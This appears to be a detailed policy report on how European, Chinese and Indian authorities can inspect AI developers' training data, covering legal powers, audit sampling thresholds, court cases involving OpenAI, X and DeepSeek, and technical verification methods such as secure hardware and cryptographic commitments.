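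Inspectors can check even a very large corpus by reading a random sample. Suppose LinkedIn's filters left sensitive information in 1% of posts. An inspector who read 300 posts chosen at random from the filtered data would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of those, and one person could read them all in a day or two. Sampling would probably miss one particular résumé, but a search for the engineer's name might find it. It is harder to verify that the data the inspector sees is the data the company trained on.

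The regulator also has limited resources. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million. It received 16,160 new cases that year, 45% more than in 2024, and most had nothing to do with AI training. It does use its power to enter premises when it has a specific suspicion. In 2025, its inspectors made an unannounced visit to a children's hospital after whistleblowers raised concerns about how the hospital handled data. But outsiders rarely know enough about training data to raise a specific suspicion.

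### The Grok inquiry

In 2024, the social network X used Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok and refused when the Irish regulator asked it to stop voluntarily. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*, the regulator then applied urgently to the court, and X undertook to stop using the posts and deleted the dataset. This protected users, but the deletion also removed the most direct evidence of which posts X had used.

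In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of publicly accessible posts by European users to develop the Grok models. It is examining whether X had a legal basis, whether this use was compatible with the original purpose of the posts, and whether X told users enough about it. X can't withdraw from a formal inquiry as it could from a voluntary process. By the end of 2025, X had answered several rounds of written questions and the regulator was still gathering information. The regulator's account mentions no inspection of the datasets or the models.

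Regulators acted faster on Grok's outputs than on its training. In January 2026, people used Grok to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including minors, and data protection authorities in Ireland, the UK and Canada opened inquiries, according to *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (Sun, 2026). By June, the Canadian authority had found that the image generator broke privacy law. Anyone could see the images, whereas the Irish inquiry into training depends on records that only X holds.

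### Italy's fine and the lead authority

The Irish regulator leads these cases because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. If a company uses personal data across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment is the lead authority. It sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can raise objections. If the lead authority doesn't accept a reasoned objection, the EDPB decides the dispute. Another authority can act alone only in limited situations, such as when a case affects people only in its own country, when it needs urgent temporary measures, or when the lead authority declines the case. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can investigate it.

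OpenAI was in that position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Italian authority, the Garante, ordered a block on 30 March 2023 and let the service return on 28 April. It sent OpenAI formal objections in January 2024. On 15 February the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment, and on 2 November the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* covers these events up to 18 March 2026, when the Court of Rome annulled the decision. The same court had suspended it a year earlier, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

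The Garante had accused OpenAI of training its models without a legal basis, giving people inadequate information, failing to verify users' ages, failing to report a data breach and not running an information campaign that the authority had ordered. The court did not rule on any of these accusations. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal and the court needed only the first, that the Garante was no longer competent to act once Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority.

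The Garante had anticipated the problem and sent Ireland the part of the case about continuing breaches, keeping the breaches it considered finished before February 2024. The court rejected this division, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up its main EU establishment before a final decision. The other authorities investigating OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland. The court still split the legal costs because the question was new.

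ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, arguing that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country and that OpenAI had no recognised establishment in Ireland at the time of the launch. If this is right, no authority could punish breaches that ended before February 2024. The paper adds that DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could end all those cases by opening an EU office just before the first fine.

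The danger is real but less certain than the scholars suggest. The EDPB opinion says that pending cases move to the new lead authority, which makes little sense if that authority can't decide them. Ireland's position is also stronger for anything that continued after February 2024. If OpenAI still stored the original corpus then, or ran a model whose weights contained personal data from it, the Irish regulator could investigate that storage or use without relying on its power over the launch. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU, and the scholars suggest a court should refer it there.

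The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a company can't change its supervisor by opening an office. But the Act doesn't expressly give the Commission the right to see a model's training corpus. The GDPR gives that right to the Irish regulator, which would now have to use it on a model that OpenAI trained before 2023.

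## What Indian and Chinese regulators can inspect

Ireland's regulator looks at AI products before launch when companies voluntarily bring it their plans. In China, a company must do a safety assessment and file with the authorities before it can offer the public a general chatbot. India has no such check, and its data protection regulator still has no members.

### Filing a chatbot in China

China's binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. Technical documents support them with more specific requirements, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains. A company does its own security assessment or hires an outside assessor, then applies to the provincial office of the CAC, the internet regulator. The application includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the data labelling rules, the list of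 blocked keywords and the test questions for the model. The provincial office reviews the application, tries out the model and sends the file to the CAC in Beijing for a decision. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. A company that builds a product on somebody else's filed model only has to register with the provincial office.

The application describes the training data but doesn't contain it. Officials can ask for more during an inspection under Article 19 of the Interim Measures. The provider must then explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and give officials the necessary technical and data support. This goes further than the EU's AI Act does for general-purpose models, because that support could include samples of the corpus. However, the Measures don't define how much support is necessary.

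Chinese officials have stronger powers when they suspect misuse of personal information. The Personal Information Protection Law lets them question staff, copy contracts and records, enter premises and examine equipment. If they have evidence that a company used equipment for a violation, they can seize it with the approval of their agency's head, without a judge's permission.

### Records of where training data came from

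An inspector can trace a document to its source only if the developer kept a record. GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard that supports the filing system, requires such records in clause 4.1.3, and its Appendix B describes how to test them. The standard is based on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the same national committee. These are the records and the smallest samples in CSET's translation:

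| Training data | What the provider needs | Smallest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | Compliance with the licence, or written authorisation | 10% of the datasets |
| Data it collected or produced itself | Collection records, such as the time and source | 1,000 items, of which 100 get a further check for data that others had refused to let it collect |
| Bought data | A contract, the seller's commitments and evidence on source, quality and safety, and proof that the provider reviewed them | 10% of the transactions |
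| What users typed in | Records of their authorisation | 10% of the data, or 1,000 items |

Every sampled record has to be in order for the provider to pass.

If 1% of the items had no collection record, the test of those records would almost certainly find at least one, because it uses a random sample of 1,000. The further check is weaker because it samples only 100. If the provider had ignored robots.txt or a person's refusal for 1% of its data, this check would miss it about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The check of open datasets is weaker still. A developer that used 20 of them may have to show licences for only two, which would leave a 90% chance of missing a single dataset without a valid licence.

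When a dataset consists of links, the standard says a provider that downloads the linked content for training must treat it as data it collected itself. A developer that trained on LAION-5B would therefore need its own collection records for the images and couldn't refer an inspector to LAION.

The rule on bought data could protect patients and bank customers, who rarely know that anyone has sold their records. If a seller can't vouch for the data's source and provide supporting documents, the provider may not train on it. An inspector could use those documents to trace data from a chatbot company back to, for example, a hospital in Chengdu.

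The companion standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day and, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, requires traceability throughout model development. *GB/T 45652-2025* (2025) lists China's general specification for protecting personal information among its essential references. Tracing data through development requires source metadata, which labels each document with its origin and date, and a processing log, which shows what each filter removed or changed. If a chatbot gave out somebody's address, an inspector with both records could find the page it came from and check whether the privacy filter had run on that page.

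With good records, an inspector can find out whether a particular page was in the corpus, which membership inference can rarely establish for a page the model was trained on only once. But the provider writes the records, and the tests in Appendix B consist largely of reading them, so they would catch a careless provider much more easily than a dishonest one.

### What the content tests measure

Appendix B also requires tests of the training data. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable. The threshold for software is probably higher because software overlooks problems that a person would notice.

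A sample of 4,000 is large enough that a corpus with 5% unacceptable text would almost never pass. But the result is a single score for all kinds of "illegal and unhealthy" content, from subversion and pornography to violations of privacy. If 3% of a corpus violated people's personal information rights and the rest was faultless, readers who recognised every violation would score it at about 97%, and software that recognised half of them would score it at 98.5%. The corpus would pass both checks, even though a corpus of a billion documents would contain 30 million violations.

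Readers also can't recognise most violations from the text alone. A post about someone's depression looks the same in the corpus whether or not she gave separate consent. Readers can judge whether a document insults a national hero much more easily than whether its subject agreed to its use.

Most of the questions for testing the finished model are also about topics other than privacy. A provider needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. Privacy and personal information rights together therefore need at least 40. If a test used questions in that proportion, a model that failed every privacy question would lose 2 percentage points and could still pass, because the pass mark is 90%.

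A separate set of at least 500 questions checks whether the model refuses when it should. This set must cover politics, violence, pornography and discrimination, but it doesn't have to include any question about a private person. Another 500 check that the model doesn't refuse questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, heroic martyrs, gender and health. After an important update, the provider repeats the assessment in-house.

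The state learns far more from this process than the public does. Clause 6.2 requires a chatbot's website to disclose the service's intended uses and limitations, summary information on its models and algorithms, and the personal information it collects from users. It doesn't require a description of the training data. The CAC publishes the names of filed services and their providers, but not their assessments. Users must be able to stop a service from training on what they type, and the setting should be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

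### China's compliance audits

Since May 2025, the CAC's Measures on personal information protection compliance audits have required any company that handles personal information on more than 10 million people to audit its own compliance with privacy rules at least once every two years. Smaller companies choose a reasonable interval. A 2023 draft would have required yearly audits of companies with information on more than a million people.

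A company can use its own staff for a routine audit, and the Measures don't require it to submit the report. The authorities can order it to hire an outside auditor if they find serious risks, if its activities may harm many people, or if information on at least a million people leaks. The company pays for the ordered audit, sends the authorities the report and corrects the problems.

The audit guidelines attached to the Measures cover information that is already public. Auditors check, for example, whether a company still uses such information about people who have clearly refused. At an AI developer, they would ask how it applies a refusal to a web corpus. However, the 10 million threshold suits companies that can count their accounts. A developer that has scraped the Chinese web surely holds information on more people than that, but it has no list of them and could claim not to know the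 number.

### India's Data Protection Board

The Indian government founded the Data Protection Board in November 2025, with its headquarters in the National Capital Region, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*. A year later it still hadn't filled the Board's seats, Hindustan Times reported. Even with members, the Board can't investigate developers until May 2027. The commencement notice, the Government of India's *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025), brought the sections on the Board's membership into force at once but delayed those on inquiries and fines by eighteen months.

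The delay causes a problem in the courts. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, notes that a growing number of judgments refer litigants to the Board. Section 39 of the Act, in force since November 2025, bars civil courts from hearing any matter that the Board has the power to decide. The better reading is that this bar has almost no effect until the Board gets its powers, because until then the Board can decide almost nothing. A litigant whom a judge has already referred to the Board may have to appeal to establish that.

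Suppose in June 2027 the teacher in Pune discovers that a chatbot can repeat what the newspaper reported about her. She must first complain to the company, which may take up to 90 days to respond. She can then go to the Board, which decides whether there are enough grounds for an inquiry. The Board should finish the inquiry within six months but can extend it by three months at a time. Her case could easily last until spring 2028, even without an appeal.

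During an inquiry the Board has some of the powers of a civil court. It can summon witnesses, order a company to produce documents, and inspect "any data", which is broad enough to cover a training corpus. It can't take away equipment if that may disrupt the company's daily work, so the Board's staff would probably have to search the corpus on the company's machines. The Board can issue binding directions and, for a significant breach, impose a fine. The fine goes to the government, and the Act gives the teacher no compensation.

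The Board's main weakness as an inspector of AI training is that it can't open an inquiry on its own. It needs a complaint, a company's report of a data breach, a court's direction, or a reference from the central or a state government. The teacher was unusual in finding a trace of herself in a chatbot, and most people whose data is in a corpus will never find a reason to complain. The Board can also order someone to pay costs for a false or frivolous complaint. An honest mistake shouldn't count as either, but the risk may deter people who have to guess what the training data contains.

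### Yearly audits of large Indian companies

The Act's other route to training data is through companies that the government designates as significant data fiduciaries. In designating a company, the government may consider the volume and sensitivity of its data and the risks to people's rights, elections, security and public order. The company behind a popular chatbot could qualify on almost any of these grounds. A designated company must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent data auditor.

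Under Rule 13 of MeitY's Rules, a designated company must carry out an impact assessment and an audit every twelve months. The impact assessment describes why the company uses personal data and how it manages the risks to people. Whoever carries out the assessment and audit reports the "significant observations" to the Board. A company that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to ₹150 crore. The twelve months run from designation, so a company the government designates in May 2027 could wait until May 2028 to complete its first audit.

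India's yearly report to the Board is a stronger routine duty than anything in China's audit Measures. But the Act and the Rules don't set sample sizes or pass marks, or specify whether the auditor must open any training files. An auditor might read 4,000 documents from the corpus, or only the company's policy on collecting them. The auditor also decides which observations are significant enough to report.

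The audit covers compliance with the Act, which doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. A developer, which pays its own auditor, could claim that its whole web corpus is exempt and therefore outside the audit. A conscientious auditor would reply that somebody has to check this, because the friend's comment and the newspaper report on the teacher's blog aren't exempt. The Rules don't settle the disagreement.

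Rule 13(3) also requires a designated company to take care to verify that its software, including its algorithms, isn't likely to put people's rights at risk. The rule lists software for hosting, displaying, modifying, storing and sharing personal data, among other uses, but doesn't mention training. A chatbot that recites a phone number is arguably displaying it, so the rule probably covers the chatbot's answers. Whether the rule covers how the developer assembled the training corpus is less clear. The company makes this check itself, and Rule 13 doesn't expressly require it to report the result.

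### What the Indian government can demand

The central government will be able to get information from companies without going through the Board. Section 36 of the Act lets it require any data fiduciary to supply information for the Act's purposes, and Rule 23 lists who may ask and why. An official of MeitY can ask for information to decide whether to designate a company as a significant data fiduciary. Other officials can ask for personal data that the state needs for national security or to perform any function under Indian law.

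Under this power, MeitY could ask a developer how much personal data it trains on before the Board had received any complaint. But the power also lets the state obtain the data for its own use. If disclosure could harm national security, the government can forbid the company to tell the person concerned, so a chatbot user might never learn that an agency had asked for her conversations. The Rules require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year for the same purposes.

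The public can see much less. The Rules don't require anyone to publish an audit report. Anyone could ask the Board for one under the Right to Information Act, though that law lets public bodies withhold commercial secrets. The data protection Act has also widened the Right to Information Act's exemption for personal information. The exemption used to cover only information that was unrelated to public activity or whose release would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy, and it let officials release even that in the public interest. Since November 2025 it has covered all personal information without its own public-interest exception, though the law's general public-interest override remains. A journalist who asked which patients' records a ministry had passed to an AI developer could expect a refusal.

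The Digital News Publishers Association's case in the Supreme Court could still change the Act. Its reported arguments concern notice, consent and deletion, so even a victory might leave the government's power to demand information unchanged.

### How independent the inspectors are

| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main inspector | A Board that the government appoints | The CAC, which belongs to both the government and the Communist Party |
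| Who can start an investigation | Complainants, courts and governments, or a company that reports a breach | The authorities |
| Who chooses the outside auditor | The company | The company, even when the authorities order the audit |
| Power to seize equipment | Not if it may disrupt the company's work | Yes, with the agency head's approval |
| Check before launch | None | Filing, for public services that could influence opinion |

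The Act requires India's Board to function as an independent body, but the government has many ways to influence it. The government appoints the chairperson on the recommendation of a committee under the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, and the other members on the recommendation of a committee under MeitY's top official. Members serve two-year terms and can be reappointed, so anyone who wants a second term depends on the ministry's goodwill. The Board needs the government's approval to hire staff, many of whom will be on loan from government bodies. Laws that create regulators are usually assumed to make them independent, but Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, expects the Board to be an exception.

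MeitY also runs the IndiaAI Mission, which gives Indian developers subsidised computing power, so a ministry that wants Indian models to succeed will help choose the people who investigate them. The government can also exempt start-ups from the rules on significant data fiduciaries, including the audit requirement. This doesn't mean the Board will be lenient with developers. Its members have some protection, since the government can't cut their pay after appointing them and must hear them before removing them.

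The CAC does not claim to be independent of the government. It is better able to act against a company than India's Board, because it can investigate without a complaint and keep a chatbot off the market. Its officials also test the model themselves rather than rely entirely on the company's assessment. But it uses these powers mainly to enforce the Party's limits on speech, so a developer risks more if its chatbot breaks those limits in an answer about Tiananmen Square than if it leaks a phone number.

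Neither country has an independent inspector for models that the state trains. In India, the government can exempt any state body from the whole Act on grounds such as security or public order. If it exempted a police agency that trained a model on phone records, the Board could not inspect the records or the model. China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies, but when one breaks it, the usual remedy is for a higher state body or the responsible department to order it to correct the problem.

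## When deletion and borders put the evidence out of reach

A regulator with all the legal powers it needs may still be unable to inspect a developer's records. The developer may have deleted them, sometimes because privacy law required it to, or may hold them in a country that forbids giving them to foreign authorities.

X deleted its Grok dataset under pressure from the Irish regulator before the formal inquiry began. The GDPR also requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. Developers have the least reason to keep the text that a privacy filter removes from a corpus, even though that text is the best evidence of how well the filter works.

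### The ChatGPT logs in New York

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training on its articles without permission, and other publishers joined it. US courts expect the parties to a lawsuit to keep relevant evidence, including data they would normally delete. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations, which might show the chatbot reproducing their articles, but users can delete their chats.

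In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't told her whether it would keep those chats. Wang then ordered it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

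She wanted to find out whether the deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Suppose 1% of all chats reproduce a news article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the others. The share among the remaining chats is then

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.56%

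An expert who studied only the remaining chats would underestimate the problem by almost half. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because the missing chats differ from the ones that are left.

Wang refused to reconsider, finding it too early to decide whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*). In August she approved an agreement to sample the chats marked for deletion (MLex, *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge*, 2025). OpenAI's duty to preserve new ones ended on 26 September (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). It still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed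 to keep preserving chats from accounts associated with about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

Protecting Europeans' privacy therefore meant that the publishers lost evidence of what ChatGPT had shown European readers. The GDPR didn't clearly require OpenAI to delete these chats, because its right to erasure has an exception for data that is necessary for legal claims. But OpenAI would have struggled to show that keeping every European's deleted chats was necessary for a lawsuit about news articles.

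The court took a different approach to chats that users hadn't deleted. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats after removing identifying details. She considered this adequate for users' privacy alongside a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and how they may use it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Since filters are poor at removing indirect clues from free text, the limits on access probably protect users more than removing names does. In March 2026 she added 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Later logs would show only what the filter let through, not what the model could reproduce without it.

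In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI calls the allegations false and an attempt to invade its users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the main claims need a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

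### The opposite argument in Delhi

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi over the use of its articles. OpenAI promised to stop using them, but ANI also wanted it to delete the copies it already had. OpenAI replied that the American lawsuits obliged it under US law "to preserve, and not delete, the said training data", according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI tells India court ChatGPT data removal will breach US legal obligations*. In the same month, in New York, OpenAI cited privacy laws as a reason not to keep chats.

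The two arguments are compatible because one concerned users' chats and the other concerned the training corpus. But OpenAI's duty to US courts doesn't require it to train on ANI's articles. It could keep one sealed copy as evidence and remove the articles from every corpus it still uses, which would give ANI most of what it wanted.

In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI, concerned about the effect on Indian AI development and ChatGPT's users (Bar and Bench, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). But it rejected OpenAI's argument that training on US servers put the case beyond Indian copyright law, describing storage there as only the "terminal step" of a process that began with copying works from India (Conventus Law, *ANI v Open AI*). An Indian court could therefore still order deletion at the end of the case,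 and OpenAI would then have to satisfy judges in both India and the US.

The GDPR already provides for sealed copies. Under Article 18, a person can ask a company to restrict the use of their data instead of erasing it, for example if the company used it unlawfully or the person needs it for a legal claim. The company may then store the data but do almost nothing else with it. If the engineer in Lyon is thinking of suing a developer, restriction is a better request than erasure, because erasure would destroy the proof. Sealing X's dataset would have stopped the training and kept the posts for the later inquiry. A sealed copy can still leak, however.

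### Sensitive data for bias tests

Deletion also makes it harder to test for discrimination. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 288 of 900 applicants from an ethnic majority (32%) and 18 of 100 from a minority (18%). Someone who doesn't know the applicants' ethnicity sees only that the tool shortlisted 30.6% of them. To find the gap, a tester needs ethnicity data, which the GDPR normally prohibits companies from using.

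The AI Act has an exception that allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the original version, Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, so a chatbot developer can now rely on it. The recitals give the example of scoring tools for public permits, which can be biased without counting as high-risk. The National Law Review reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended in January that such use be strictly necessary and clearly limited, and strict necessity remains a condition.

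Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. A company may use special categories of data to detect and correct bias only if all of these conditions hold:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits on reuse and strong security, including pseudonymisation, protect the data;
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents it;
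- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties probably excludes a university team that wants to repeat the test. An audit firm hired by the company might argue that it isn't an "other party", but the Article doesn't settle this. A regulator can demand the data under its own powers, but only while the data exists. Once the company has corrected the bias and deleted the data, an inspector can read the test report but can't rerun the test. The company also has to collect sensitive data again to check whether an update has brought the bias back.

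The wider exception will probably help more with narrow tools than with chatbots. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a tool built for one task has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, so different testers can reproduce a result. A general-purpose model might both screen job applicants and write children's stories. Its testers use general sets of questions, which often don't resemble what people do with the model. Ethnic data can show that a recruitment tool treats applicants unequally, but a chatbot has no comparable single test.

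### Laws that block foreign requests

Evidence that still exists may be in a country that won't release it. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval (Cyber Policy Portal translation). Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same ban to personal information (Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*). Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that Article 36 doesn't name the approving authority or describe a procedure. The fine for providing data without approval is up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious. The Chinese term for "law enforcement" normally includes administrative regulators, so the ban probably covers requests from a European data protection authority.

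According to an official commentary quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests*, foreign requests should go through the Chinese authorities under the relevant treaties and laws. In a civil case, a US court would do this by sending a formal request under the Hague Evidence Convention. US judges can still order a Chinese company to produce documents directly, and the company must then either disobey the order or break Chinese law.

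In April 2026 China added a broader rule. Article 6 of Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) lets the government designate a foreign measure as improper, taking into account whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign country. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so without permission. For example, if Beijing designated an Italian order to a Chinese developer, the developer would need permission to obey it. The rule applies only to measures that the government has designated.

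Article 48 of the GDPR also limits foreign requests. A foreign court's or authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. But a company can still use the GDPR's other grounds for transfers, including one for data necessary for legal claims. A developer in Lyon could therefore send a US court a few relevant chats without asking a regulator first, while a developer in Chengdu would need approval to send even one.

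### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025. That month, Italy's Garante asked the company which personal data it collected, from what sources and on what legal basis, what it had trained its models on, and whether it stored data in China. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop using Italians' data.

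Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, describes investigations in 13 European jurisdictions and reports that every authority that considered DeepSeek's argument rejected it. The table combines his account with the Garante's questions.

| Authority | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Answers about data and training, then an end to the use of Italians' data | A denial that EU law applied; the ban was still in force a year later |
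| Greece | A representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires | An appointment in late May 2025 |
| Berlin | Removal of the app from Apple's and Google's stores | Both companies declined |
| South Korea | Compliance with its privacy law | A suspension of the service, an opt-out from training and an end to transfers to a Beijing company |

None of these results gave a regulator access to the training corpus. DeepSeek has since offered European users an opt-out from training as well, but Christakis doubts that European authorities can check whether it works. He attributes South Korea's better result to its regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawful data. DeepSeek resumed service there within ten weeks.

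The Berlin authority accused DeepSeek of transferring data to China without adequate safeguards. Christakis considers this the wrong charge. DeepSeek's privacy policy says the company collects, processes and stores personal data directly in China, so no European company exports anything. Under the EDPB's own guidelines, the transfer rules don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users in Europe. DeepSeek still needs a legal basis and adequate security, and a case on those grounds would be stronger. Even if the authority won that case, China would still ban giving stored data to foreign authorities.

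Italy's order protects the chats of people who would otherwise have used the app, but it doesn't affect what the model had already learned. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, an Italian company can run the model on its own servers and keep the chats in Italy. But if the engineer's résumé was in DeepSeek's training data, any trace of it would be in the Italian copy too. Worldwide, downloads of DeepSeek rose by 960% while pressure from regulators was at its height.

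Published weights also let regulators test DeepSeek's models without the company's help. A US government centre ran the models on its own machines and found that they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models. Because DeepSeek's servers weren't involved, this behaviour had to come from the weights. Regulators could look for memorised phone numbers in the same way, though they would need other evidence to tell real numbers from invented ones.

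### Inspecting data where it is

Inspectors don't always need a copy of the data. The simplest alternative is to read it on the developer's premises, as Irish inspectors can at a company with an office in Dublin. But Italian inspectors can't enter a building in China without Chinese permission.

An inspector can also search data where it is held. In autumn 2024 OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on virtual machines it controlled. In November its engineers erased search results from one of them, and the publishers said they had lost a week's work. The publishers didn't accuse OpenAI of doing this deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings they had requested. The incident and the later dispute about hidden search tools show how much this kind of search depends on the company under inspection.

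To protect the people in the data, the software can return only totals and add random noise to them using differential privacy. If one document can change a count by at most 1, the noise is typically about 1/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, a count of 12,400 phone numbers, each in a different document, would typically be off by about 2. That is accurate enough to judge a filter, but the noise also hides whether any one document is there, so the engineer could not get an answer about a single résumé. Each further question weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up.

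Even aggregated data may be hard to send abroad. Article 36 covers data of any kind, and Wu reports in *China's AI firms hit fragmented global rules as overseas expansion gathers pace* that Chinese executives complain of long waits for export approval, even for anonymised or aggregated data.

Secure hardware lets an inspector and a developer who distrust each other run a test together. Some processors can isolate a program in encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't normally read. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The inspector checks that the right test is running, and the developer checks that the program will output only the agreed result, then releases the key that decrypts its data. But in 2025 researchers extracted such signing keys by attaching equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory. That is a serious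 weakness in an audit, because the developer usually has physical access to the server.

None of these methods shows that the data is the same data the model trained on. Cryptographic commitments address this problem. They use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number. Changing one comma changes the number completely, and nobody can feasibly find another file with the same number. A developer could use it as follows:

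1. Before training, it calculates a hash for every document in the corpus.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single number remains, called the root.
3. It gives the root to a regulator. The root is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the text.
4. If an inspector later asks about a document, the developer supplies the document and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. The inspector recalculates the root and compares.

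For a billion documents, the path has about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. The developer can't replace the corpus with a cleaner one after a complaint, because the root would change. But it could still have trained on text it never committed to. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that developers also commit to saved copies of the model and to the order of the data, so that an inspector can repeat randomly chosen stages of training and compare the results. If a developer used hidden data in 10% of the stages, repeating 20 random stages would catch it about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

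Commitments are also compatible with erasure. The developer can delete the engineer's résumé but keep its hash, so every other document can still be checked. A plain hash of something short isn't safe, because a computer could hash every French phone number until one matched. The developer should therefore add a long random number to each document before hashing it, and destroy that number along with the document. If the developer gave the engineer the random number and the path before destroying them, the engineer could still use an exact copy of the résumé to prove that it had been in the corpus.

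| Method | What a good result proves | Known use by public authorities |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | What the data shown to the inspector contains | Routine in data protection, but rarely reported for a training corpus |
| Queries on the developer's machines | Totals or matches, if the search tool is sound | A US court case, but no known use by a regulator on a training corpus |
| Secure hardware | Which program produced the result | A 2024 trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute on a small public model, but no known use by a regulator on a training corpus |
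| Commitments | That the corpus hasn't changed since the developer committed to it | None known |

### Researchers without a right of access

Independent researchers mostly have no right to see training data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks such as disinformation, but it doesn't give them a general right to inspect AI developers' training data. India's research exemption doesn't require companies to share their data either. The experts in the New York case can see what the court requires OpenAI to produce, but the protective order stops them from publishing it freely.

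Researchers therefore depend on developers that publish their corpora, and privacy law discourages publication. Publishing a web corpus also releases any passport numbers the developer's filters missed, as happened with CommonPool. If the developer keeps the corpus secret, the passport holders are less exposed, which helps the developer in the European balancing test, but outsiders can't find or count the passport numbers.

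Statistical offices have a similar problem with tax and health records. Many let approved researchers analyse the records in a secure room or over a controlled connection, and staff check the results for personal details before releasing them. Developers could open training corpora in the same way, but the EU, India and China do not require them to.
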